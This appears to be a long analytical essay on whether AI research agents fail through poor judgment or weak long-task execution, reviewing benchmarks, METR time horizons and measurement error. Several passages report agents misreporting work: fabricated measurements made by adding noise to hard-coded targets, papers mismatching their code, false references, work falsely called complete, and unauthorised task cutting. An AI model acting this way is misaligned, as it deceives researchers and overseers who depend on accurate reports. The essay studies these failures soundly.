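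Some of the papers looked good enough on a first reading. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reads only the manuscript, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human-written submissions to ICLR averaged 5.42 after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate. But the tool is bad at distinguishing good papers from bad ones. It rated accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, compared with a gap of 1.52 points in human reviewers' scores. Both agents in the shadow evaluations gave the tool's favourable reviews too much weight.

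Zhang and colleagues then also gave AI reviewers access to the code and logs, and every agent's average score fell. Part of the drop may come from using different reviewers, whose strictness varied a lot. The manual checks are stronger evidence, because two people compared each paper with the files behind it.

| Agent | Papers that didn't match their files | Papers with false references | Papers with too little experimental evidence |
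|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% | 82% |

One Claude Code paper reported tests on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. In another case, Kimi Code wrote the desired results into its program and generated each "measurement" by adding random variation to them. A reader would struggle to detect either problem from the paper alone.

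Codex was the most accurate, partly because it attempted less. It often ran a narrow experiment and called the paper a pilot study. This avoids overclaiming, but a paper with little evidence still doesn't answer its research question. Claude Code attempted more and made more false claims. Kimi Code did worst on all three measures, so a trade-off between ambition and accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences.

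Checking the files takes more than rerunning the code. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Text* that a program can reproduce a paper's numbers without using the method the paper describes. Reading the code is not enough either, because it may contain the right method even if that method did not produce the published numbers. They therefore do both. They started with 188 projects by AutoSOTA, the system that tunes existing code, but could audit only 96, mostly because the necessary data or trained model was unavailable for the others.

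### Fifteen open problems from working scientists

Agents might do better if an expert told them in advance exactly what a good answer required. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried this with ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and listed the conditions a successful follow-up had to meet. Nine agents attempted every problem. They saw all the conditions, had no time limit, and could return to their work up to five times.

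None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. The text didn't match the code in 90 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records in 85, and 68 papers falsely described work as complete. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on four. All the papers by the other six agents failed it.

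The zero makes the work look worse than it was because missing a single condition fails the whole paper. A paper with a 95% chance of meeting each of 30 independent conditions would meet all of them only about 21% of the time. Many papers also failed because they lacked records, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation. When Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to 90% of the conditions for scientific success, four of Astra's 15 papers passed. But 83 of the 135 papers missed scientific targets, which better record-keeping would not have fixed.

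Astra also graded the papers, including its own, which matters when comparing the agents. Scientists checked some of its grading and agreed with it on whether papers had met their goals, but they read only papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their check therefore can't show whether Astra graded its own papers too generously.

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts to find out what had gone wrong.

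| Behaviour | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Checked its own work too leniently | 58 |
| Recognised a shortfall but didn't go back and fix it | 34 |
| Cut down the task without permission | 21 |

In one attempt, Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked for missing experiments against the schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 experiments were complete, and Fable 5 kept trusting it in later reviews.

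In another, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a model of the forces between atoms. The model missed its target for learning from limited data and did worse than the existing method on all three additional materials. The agent acknowledged these failures and wrote the paper anyway. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to backtrack. That is a little harsh, because the agent had made substantial attempts to improve the model and a negative result can be useful. But the agent had no deadline, and the scientist had asked for a method that worked.

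### Judgment, effort, instructions or incentives

Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about why their agents failed. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they reasoned badly or couldn't abandon an interpretation. The failures could also come from low effort, forgotten instructions, or training that rewards work that looks finished. Changing one thing at a time would help separate these explanations.

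| If the main cause is | This change should help most |
|---|---|
| Too little effort | Make the agent use its whole budget |
| Poor instruction following | Have the scaffold enforce the rules |
| Training incentives | In training, check claims against the files and reward honest reports of failure |
| Poor judgment about when to stop | Have an expert tell the agent when to start again, without suggesting a new idea |

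Low effort is probably not the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol used its entire budget and still ran weak experiments. In ResearchArena, moving Codex to much more powerful hardware didn't raise its scores. In Lee and colleagues' test, an agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones, though this comparison is weak because agents may spend longer on harder problems.

Forgotten instructions explain why the agents broke the page limits and left out some of the experiments, and may also explain some of the rushed exploration. Kirgis and colleagues barred the agents from writing a paper in the first 48 hours, but let a subagent waive the rule if it considered the exploration sufficient. Removing the waiver would be an easy way to test this explanation. If an agent explored for two full days and still rejected its best ideas based on results from tiny datasets, following the rule would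 not have been enough to fix its exploration.

Training incentives are a plausible cause of the false claims. Some agents made such claims far more often than others did on the same tasks, so they aren't an unavoidable result of doing research with AI. They can also become rarer quickly. Opus 5 met 60% of the integrity conditions in *Into the Unknown*, and its successor, Opus 5.5, met 90%. The increase on the conditions for the research itself was smaller, from 67% to 80%. Accurate reporting may therefore be easier to improve than the research, although these results don't show what Anthropic changed.

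Poor judgment best explains how the agents handled criticism in the shadow evaluations. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the authors later considered decisive, but the agents weighted them about the same as minor complaints. The reviewers deserve only limited credit, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally perceptive.

Having an expert tell the agent to start again would show which part of judgment it lacks. If the agent then found a good approach, its main weakness would be knowing when to stop. If it chose another weak approach, it would also lack good ideas or a sense of what evidence those ideas need. Giving the same draft to a fresh copy of the model would test whether the long history of failed attempts had kept the agent from changing course. Taste-Bench isolates a similar choice by asking models to pick the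 better direction at a recorded decision point.

Human researchers should attempt the same questions with the same budget and six-day limit. If they too wrote weak negative papers, the time limit would explain part of what now looks like a failure of AI judgment.

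## Whether judgment is a separate skill or ability at long tasks

The agents in the shadow evaluations repaired nearly every technical fault but chose badly between research directions. They may lack judgment as a distinct skill, or their bad choices may reflect a broader inability to keep a six-day project on course. If judgment is a separate skill, it could lag for years while everything else improved, but if it is part of the ability to complete long tasks, it would arrive as AI time horizons grow.

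*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that explains the AI Futures Model, treats taste as a separate skill from coding, which is why the model has separate stages for them. But the two are not independent in the model, because both improve with effective compute, which combines the amount of training compute with the efficiency of the software. In a comment on the post, a reader who had discussed the model with its developers suggested instead that coding and taste might be two ends of one spectrum, from small tasks to large ones.

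### How small errors add up

Suppose a project needs $n$ decisions, each is right with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the project. The chance of success is

$$p^n$$

With 20 decisions, an agent that is right 95% of the time gets all of them right only 36% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds 82% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how many steps an agent can complete at a success rate $s$:

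$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. At 99% accuracy the task can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9% about 693. On the long-task view, AI time horizons have been growing because each decision has become a little more reliable, which means judgment has been improving all along.

But the formula works for any kind of step, including steps that need no judgment. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total, so the models had nothing to plan. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering lasted far longer, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps. Time horizons could therefore grow a great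 deal through better execution alone.

### Recovering from mistakes

The formula also assumes that no mistake can be undone. If an agent notices and reverses a share $r$ of its wrong decisions in time, its effective accuracy per decision is

$$p + (1-p)r$$

| Share of mistakes reversed | Chance of success with 20 decisions, each right 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 60% |
| Four in five | 82% |
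| Nine in ten | 90% |

An agent that is right 95% of the time and reverses four in five of its mistakes does as well as one that is right 99% of the time and never reverses any. This comparison leaves out the time a reversal takes, which can be weeks in a real project.

A crash is easy to notice, but a poor research direction can produce plausible results for a long time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, concludes that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In one comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly and fixed only 16.7%. The stronger model's few errors were probably harder ones, but accuracy and error correction evidently don't have to improve together.

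There is some indirect evidence about recovery in longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that METR's data fit a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need. In February 2026, Ord changed position because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton, which found that the risk falls as a task goes on. If $H$ is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

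$$0.5^{(t/H)^k}$$

where $k = 1$ means a constant risk and a lower $k$ means a risk that falls faster. As Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, $k$ is about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, this gives AI agents a 6% chance of success and people 20%, compared with 0.1% under a constant risk.

As models improved, their overall risk fell but $k$ hardly changed. If $k$ measures the ability to recover, models gained longer horizons without getting better at recovering, which favours the separate-skill view. But $k$ may measure something else, since the same curve would appear if an agent could do some kinds of task at any length and others not at all. A different curve also fits the data slightly better.

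### Taste-Bench

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests decisions inside long tasks. It defines taste as the ability to make good long-horizon decisions, which already leans towards the long-task view. Its test, Taste-Bench, has 502 questions from recorded agent runs. In each question, the run is stopped at a fork and a model chooses between two directions without seeing what happened next.

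Pan and colleagues drew 502 questions from 2,677 runs on software tasks and 1,132 on AI research tasks. In 172 of the questions, two attempts at the same task took different directions and one did better. The other 330 are based on detours, in which an agent took one direction, hit a failure, and then finished the task another way.

In one question, the agent has to repair a language model after somebody damaged the table of numbers that represents its vocabulary. The agent has noticed that the numbers are unusually small. It can retrain the table on ordinary text, or multiply the whole table by various constants and keep the best version. Retraining cut the model's prediction error from 10.5 to 7.4, while rescaling cut it only to 10.1.

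One AI model proposed the questions and four others filtered them. They removed any question that all four could answer from the wording of the options alone, and any question where at least one of them did not agree with the recorded answer after reading the full record. Two human reviewers who saw summaries of the outcomes agreed with the recorded answer in 170 of the 172 judgments where they had a clear preference.

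Guessing would again score 25%, because models had to answer correctly in both orders. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. Accuracy fell steeply the further ahead the deciding evidence lay.

| Where the deciding evidence appears | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the record so far | 158 | 62.3% |
| Can be inferred from the record so far | 219 | 42.9% |
| In the next observation | 56 | 31.5% |
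| After further work | 69 | 21.0% |

This favours the long-task view, because the models chose worst where they had to look furthest ahead. But an excellent researcher might do no better if the evidence doesn't exist yet, and Pan and colleagues don't report how well people chose before they knew the outcome. GPT-5.5 could also see the answers when it sorted the questions into these levels, so it may have put questions in the top row because they were easy for it.

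The 21.0% is probably not the result of guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer in both orders on 448 of the 502 questions, and a model with consistent preferences unrelated to the truth would score around 50%. A score near 20% suggests that the models usually preferred the worse direction, partly because Pan and colleagues drew the questions from detours in which an agent had already found that direction attractive. Because of this selection, the 59.7% on Taste-Bench is not an agent's usual accuracy per decision and shouldn't be used in the compounding formula.

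The detours also offer some support for the view that judgment is a separate skill. In all 330 detours, the agent chose badly and still completed the task, so agents can evidently complete long tasks by recovering from poor choices, without the foresight to avoid them.

Raising reasoning from the lowest to the highest setting lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 0.2 points and raised GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2, both well within the noise. If judgment were just more of the reasoning that long tasks require, the extra reasoning should have helped, so this is weak evidence that judgment is a separate skill. It is weak because the models may have lacked the information they needed, and because more reasoning did help Opus 5.0 in TasteVal and Fable 5 in TASTE.

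### Whether judgment rises with other abilities

Across 11 models, Taste-Bench scores correlated at 0.63 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the two tests measure partly different things, but a correlation of that size is fairly ordinary for a pair of benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 between those in the same category. With so few models, the 95% interval for the Taste-Bench correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.89, so the two skills could be anything from nearly unrelated to nearly identical.

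Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension captures most of the variation across 39 benchmarks. This doesn't prove that one underlying ability produces all the scores, because newer models usually get more and better training of every kind, which could improve unrelated skills together. But for forecasting which skill arrives last, whether skills rise together matters more than why. Jaffe and Sherburn found that experimental taste has risen with Epoch AI's general index, which is probably the best evidence against the view that some part of judgment is failing to improve while the rest does.

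### Training on hindsight

Pan and colleagues then tried to teach judgment to Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. One copy, the teacher, saw which direction had worked and wrote out reasoning that led to it. Another copy, the student, saw only the question and learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning. Pan and colleagues split the 390 software questions into halves that shared no tasks, trained a student on each half and tested it on the other. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.9%, slightly above Claude Opus 5's score on the same questions.

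This gain took about two hours of training on one graphics processor, with roughly 150 usable questions per student. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that judgment improves only when a model becomes more capable in general. It also suggests that judgment could be quick to train even if it is separate from execution, so being separate would be no reason to expect AI to acquire it last. The main doubt is how far the improvement generalizes. Both halves drew on the same software projects and the same method of choosing questions, so the students may have learned some habits specific to this test. Pan and colleagues did not test the students on the research questions.

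They also turned the students' choices into written advice for an agent working on 41 software tasks that the advising student had not seen in training. The agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%, compared with 39.0% when all the advice was correct. Better judgment may not account for the whole gain. Earlier runs on the same tasks had shown where the important decisions would come up, and the advice told the agent to run tests before submitting. Advice from the untrained model would have been a useful comparison.

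### Whether judgment is one skill at all

Both views treat judgment as a single thing. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centric Research*, divide research decisions into 24 types.

| Category | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation | 4 | Identify the stage of a project, rank open problems |
| Evidence and validity | 5 | Check a claim against the evidence, spot an odd result |
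| Planning | 4 | Choose the next action, decide when to stop |
| Strategy | 4 | Change direction, revise a hypothesis |
| Running the agent | 4 | Choose a tool, choose which model to use |
| Involving people | 3 | Decide when to consult an expert |

A single ability probably does not underlie all of these, since choosing a tool is close to execution and ranking open problems is close to problem selection.

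Zeng and colleagues built a test, RD-Bench, from ten of the types, with 200 cases each. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 66% on deciding when to stop, where guessing would give 33%, but only 26% on whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon a direction, where guessing would give 25%. The gap suggests that these are different skills, though fixed rules generated both the cases and the answers, and the rules may not match good judgment. In a check on an earlier version with three types, another model's answers matched the rules' answers on only 15 of 60 cases (25%), when chance was 23%. A tiny model trained on the rules' answers scored 89.4% across all ten types, compared with DeepSeek's 36.4%, which mostly shows that the rules are learnable. RD-Bench also leaves out the ranking of open problems.

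SnyderBench's uneven results on questions and designs are better evidence that judgment has several parts, because it tested the same models on both. Another comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes taste as a feel for useful experiments that researchers develop through experience and that goes out of date as their field changes. If that is right, AI could have good taste in one field and poor taste in another, and judgment would not be a single skill that AI could acquire last.

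### Results that would settle it

Most existing tests vary the length of a task and its need for judgment at the same time. A better test would vary them separately.

| | Little judgment needed | Much judgment needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Short task** | Fix a bug from a clear report | Choose the better of two experiments |
| **Long task** | Translate a large program into another language, with tests for every part | Run an open-ended research project |

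If judgment is a separate skill, AI should trail experts most in the right-hand column, even on short tasks. If it is ability at long tasks, AI should trail most in the bottom row, even when the plan is complete. If AI is ahead on some short judgments in the right-hand column and behind on others, that would be evidence against both views and for judgment being several skills.

Training experiments would be more convincing than comparisons between finished models. Developers could train one copy of a model only on decisions and another only on carrying out long, fully specified plans, then give both copies all four kinds of task. If the long-task view is right, practice with plans would improve decisions too, whereas if the separate-skill view is right, each copy would improve mainly at what it had practised. Experts who don't know the outcomes should also make the same decisions, because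 a decision that nobody can judge in advance is no evidence for either view.

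## Whether the gap comes from what can be measured

Programs usually score execution and people usually score judgment, so a model that is equally good at both could look much better at one of them.

Execution can look stronger than it is, partly because developers build tests from tasks that a program can score, and AI companies train models on the same kinds of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. The choice of tasks also affects how fast scores rise. In a January discussion of the time-horizon measure's limits, METR (2026) notes that it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. If METR guesses well, scores on those tasks will climb quickly regardless of progress on other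 tasks. Epoch AI similarly warns that the acceleration it found in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

An unreliable answer key makes a good model's judgment look worse than it is, while testing only the parts of judgment that are easy to score can make it look better. The second problem is a concern about TasteVal.

### What an unreliable answer key does to a score

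Suppose a test asks a model to pick the better of two research proposals, and experts' choices serve as the answer key. The experts pick the better proposal 80% of the time, the model picks it 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The model agrees with the key when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

The model is a better judge than the experts, but it seems to be wrong about a quarter of the time. Even a perfect model would score only 80%. If the key is right with probability $q$ and the model with probability $m$, the measured agreement is

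$$A = qm + (1-q)(1-m) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2q-1)\left(m-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

so an unreliable key multiplies the model's lead over guessing by $2q-1$. For a key that is right 80% of the time, that factor is 0.6.

| Model's true accuracy | Score with a perfect key | Key right 90% of the time | Key right 80% of the time | Key right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 58% | 56% | 54% |
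| 75% | 75% | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 66% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% |

A model that is right 90% of the time at both coding and judging would score 90% on a coding test with a perfect answer key and 74% on a judgment test with an answer key that is 80% correct. The 16-point difference would come entirely from errors in the second key.

Independent errors in the key can't explain why models do worse than people on the same test, though. These errors lower people's scores too, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. In TASTE, Fable 5 agreed with the key on 60% of pairs and researchers on an estimated 77%. If the key were right 80% of the time, the formula would put their true accuracies at about 67% and 95%, a gap of 28 points instead of 17. But 95% is implausibly high for researchers similar to those who supplied the key, so either the key is more than 80%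 accurate or the researchers tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

A false gap can appear when researchers make the same mistakes as the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 100 pairs, and a researcher is wrong on 10 of those and on 10 others where the key is right. The researcher is right on 80 pairs and also agrees with the key on 80. The model in the first example is right on 90 pairs but agrees with the key on only 74, so the researcher scores higher despite being right less often. This could easily happen if researchers in a field favor the same fashionable topics. Collecting more labels from the same group wouldn't help, because the new labels would have the same bias.

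### Two ways of scoring the same code

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested how much automatic scoring overstates how well an agent executes tasks. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed all of the developers' tests, which the agent never saw, 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without further work.

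| Problem | Share of the 11 submissions that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The researchers estimated that a submission that passed would still need about 26 minutes of human work, around a third of the time the whole task had originally taken. The agent had done the central part of the job, and much of what remained was fairly routine. So the comparison is mainly evidence that tests overstate how well agents execute, and only partly evidence of poor judgment.

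Four passing submissions are too few for the percentages to mean much, and METR advised readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, and the agent used a basic scaffold. A better scaffold might have fixed many of the problems by reminding the agent to write documentation.

Models have changed a great deal since then, but METR still finds a difference between well-specified and open-ended work. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model tested by METR had completed. On a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) also evaluated a successor, Mythos 5.2, and called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks".

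### METR's November 2026 update

METR's older tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the strongest models had reached that range by May 2026. On 20 November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer, and others that were more open-ended.

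*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities but weaker performance on tasks that need judgment. In METR's original plot, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled about every four months.

That rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. Nobody has completed some of the tasks, so METR has to estimate how long they would take a person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for this and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about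 five months of progress at one doubling every four months. The main untested risk to the doubling time is that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people.

In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, which required them to decide what is worth measuring as well as how to measure it. METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful, but that METR rated the work of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

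These two statements are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if a design can meet METR's standard without being good enough for METR to use. The first result is also hard to judge without knowing how often the same researchers would call a colleague's early design useful. The second result is easier to interpret, because it shows improvement over a year on a task that no program can score.

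It is harder to tell whether that improvement was slow. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. The two scales have no common unit, so moving from clearly below a bar to borderline above it might be a larger or a smaller advance. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Evidence from inside AI companies also suggests that benchmark horizons exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at an 80% success rate, horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark figures are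 extrapolated from scores, while the companies' figures measure quite different work, so scoring probably accounts for only part of the difference.

### Rating philosophical arguments

In another of METR's judgment tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task is probably based on Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, which METR (2026) had used to evaluate Opus 5.5 in September. The dataset contains 951 critiques of positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique overall and on criteria such as how central its target was, how well the attack succeeded and how much of the text was irrelevant. Cooper and colleagues argue that people who will never agree about free will can still often agree on whether an objection to a particular argument is good.

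One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because a person can report somebody's moral belief without making a moral claim. Three experts gave this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall. Another critique is of the second premise, which is a moral claim, because anyone who accepts it accepts whatever Aunt Dahlia believes about right and wrong. The experts gave that critique between 0.95 and 1.

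Anthropic's Opus 4 rated the mistaken critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. An unreliable answer key is a poor explanation for this error, because the experts agreed almost perfectly and anyone can follow why the critique is wrong.

Four experts rated a critique of approval voting, a system in which people can vote for several candidates. Their scores for the critique's strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. Some disagreement therefore comes from how raters divide a judgment into separate scores, and it disappears when they give a single score.

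Cooper and colleagues also use a ranking measure that gives little weight to close calls. If a model puts two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, its penalty is proportional to the difference between their human ratings. The penalty for reversing critiques rated 0.95 and 0.05 is 18 times the penalty for reversing critiques rated 0.35 and 0.30.

The dataset can still misrepresent how good a model's judgment is. Critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and the researchers' long ones are almost always strong, so a model could score well just by recognising the style. But Cooper and colleagues also added critiques that the best AI judges had disagreed on or wrongly rated highly, which makes the set harder for similar models. Cooper alone rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so many of the labels depend on one person's view.

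### Whether better measurement would close the gap

Correcting for these problems would probably shrink the gap between AI's execution and judgment scores. Human review lowers the scores for code, and allowing for an unreliable answer key raises the scores for judgment. These corrections wouldn't necessarily bring models closer to experts, because allowing for an unreliable key raises the experts' scores too.

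The best systems matched or beat experts on tests where experiments supplied the right answers, such as TasteVal and Wen and colleagues' pairs of AI ideas. Models did worse when the answers came from experts' opinions, as in TASTE and METR's philosophy task. This difference could come from mistakes that experts share, but it could also arise because the tests cover different parts of judgment. Nobody has yet tested the choice of research questions against what the questions eventually led to.

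Comparisons that hold part of the measurement constant are more informative.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 review | The agent and its tasks | Automatic tests or human review | Success falls from 38% to zero |
| TasteVal with a hidden score | The tasks and how the final result is scored | Whether the model can see its score | The compute multiplier roughly halves |
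| SnyderBench | The graders and the style of comparison | Judging the design or the question | Recent models mostly win on design and lose on questions |
| *Act As a Real Researcher* | Scoring by test scripts | Judgment tasks or hands-on tasks | The best agent does better on judgment |

SnyderBench is the strongest evidence that the gap in choosing questions doesn't come only from scoring. People judged both the questions and the designs, with help from AI graders, and the models lost on questions but won on design. Inconsistent grading of the questions can't fully explain the losses, although a bias that the graders shared could.

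Only the last comparison directly compares judgment with execution using the same kind of scoring, but the way its contributors chose the tasks makes it a poor guide. In a fairer test, the same reviewers would grade both the code and the research decisions from a set of projects, without knowing which projects were done by people and which by AI. At least two reviewers would need to grade each item independently, so that the testers could estimate how reliable the grades were for each skill.

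An unreliable answer key can also hide progress. If a model's true accuracy at choosing between proposals rose by 10 points, its measured accuracy on a test whose key is 80% correct would rise by only 6. TASTE is too small to detect a 6-point rise reliably.

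## Broad knowledge as an advantage in judgment

Some good research decisions depend mostly on knowing that a useful tool or result already exists in another field. A language model is trained on far more papers, in far more fields, than any person could read. It might therefore acquire this part of judgment early, even if it stays poor at deciding which questions are worth answering. How much it gains depends on how many useful connections in published papers have gone unnoticed, a question the information scientist Don Swanson began to investigate in the 1980s.

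### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten too much. Swanson wasn't a physician and ran no experiments. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes Swanson's reasoning in roughly these steps.

1. Search the literature on Raynaud's. A few articles report that patients have unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells.
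2. Search for other research on those properties of blood, leaving out articles with Raynaud's in the title.
3. Notice that, according to some of these articles, fish oil in the diet makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
4. Infer that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's.

Swanson connected 25 articles about fish oil's effects on blood with 34 about how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. No citations linked the two groups. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, Swanson called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge" and later linked magnesium to migraine in the same way. The search for more of these cases became a research field called literature-based discovery.

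Both links in the chain can be true and the conclusion still false, for example if thick blood accompanies Raynaud's without causing the attacks. So somebody had to test the idea on patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial that randomly assigned 32 people to take fish oil or an olive oil placebo. In a letter about the trial, Swanson quoted its conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". This is encouraging but modest support from a small trial.

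The search is harder than it looks when written out in steps. A researcher who already suspects fish oil only has to find what connects it to the disease, while one who starts from the disease alone has to sort through everything that affects anything relevant. According to *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, Swanson did not do the harder search. The paper reports a test of that search using a program that ranked everything connected to each condition. Fish oil ranked 1,025th for Raynaud's, and magnesium ranked 166th for migraine. A second scoring method put them even lower, at 1,512th and 458th. The lists included already known relationships, so not every higher entry was a rival hypothesis. But although the program found both of Swanson's links, neither scoring method singled them out as worth pursuing.

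### Why models that know so much had connected so little

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models had memorised most of human knowledge yet had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. Patel argued that a fairly intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two different things caused the same symptom and see a possible cure.

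Amodei answered that the models knew enough, at least in biology, but weren't yet skilled enough to connect the facts. The economist Tyler Cowen had joked in 2023 that models had made such connections and nobody had asked for them. He was less sure in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (February 2025).

In an April 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, the writer Scott Alexander replied that people can't do this either. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps", but few notice that all three come from an old root meaning luck until somebody points it out. Finding a connection takes good instincts about what to compare, even though checking one is easy. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, added that hardly anyone had trained models to look for connections or built tools to help them do it.

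The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, suggested that models lack something more basic. They don't learn after training, and they don't think unless somebody gives them a task, while people's minds keep wandering and sometimes hit on an idea. Gwern proposed a loop in which one model takes two random facts and looks for a link, a second model scores the link, and the system stores the good ones for later use. The trouble is that almost every pair is useless, and the number of pairs among $n$ facts is

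$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A million facts make about 500 billion pairs. If one pair in a billion led to a discovery, there would be 500 discoveries to find. But if the model screening the pairs wrongly approved one in every 10,000 useless ones, those discoveries would be mixed in with 50 million false leads. Reading more papers increases both numbers, so breadth is of little use without a very good filter.

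By June 2026, in another episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel thought AI had become able to make discoveries by connecting existing ideas. The most prominent example, a proof about distances between points, came from a model that had just been given the problem. This favours Amodei's and Kokotajlo's replies over Gwern's, because more capable models seem to have managed without daydreaming. But whoever posed the problem had already told the model where to look, and Gwern's daydreaming loop is meant to find connections that nobody would think to ask about.

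### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid does quite well. Each point well inside a large grid has 12 others exactly 5 steps away, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and each combination works in several directions. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns all those distances into 1. With the best choice of distance, the grid gives at least

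$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

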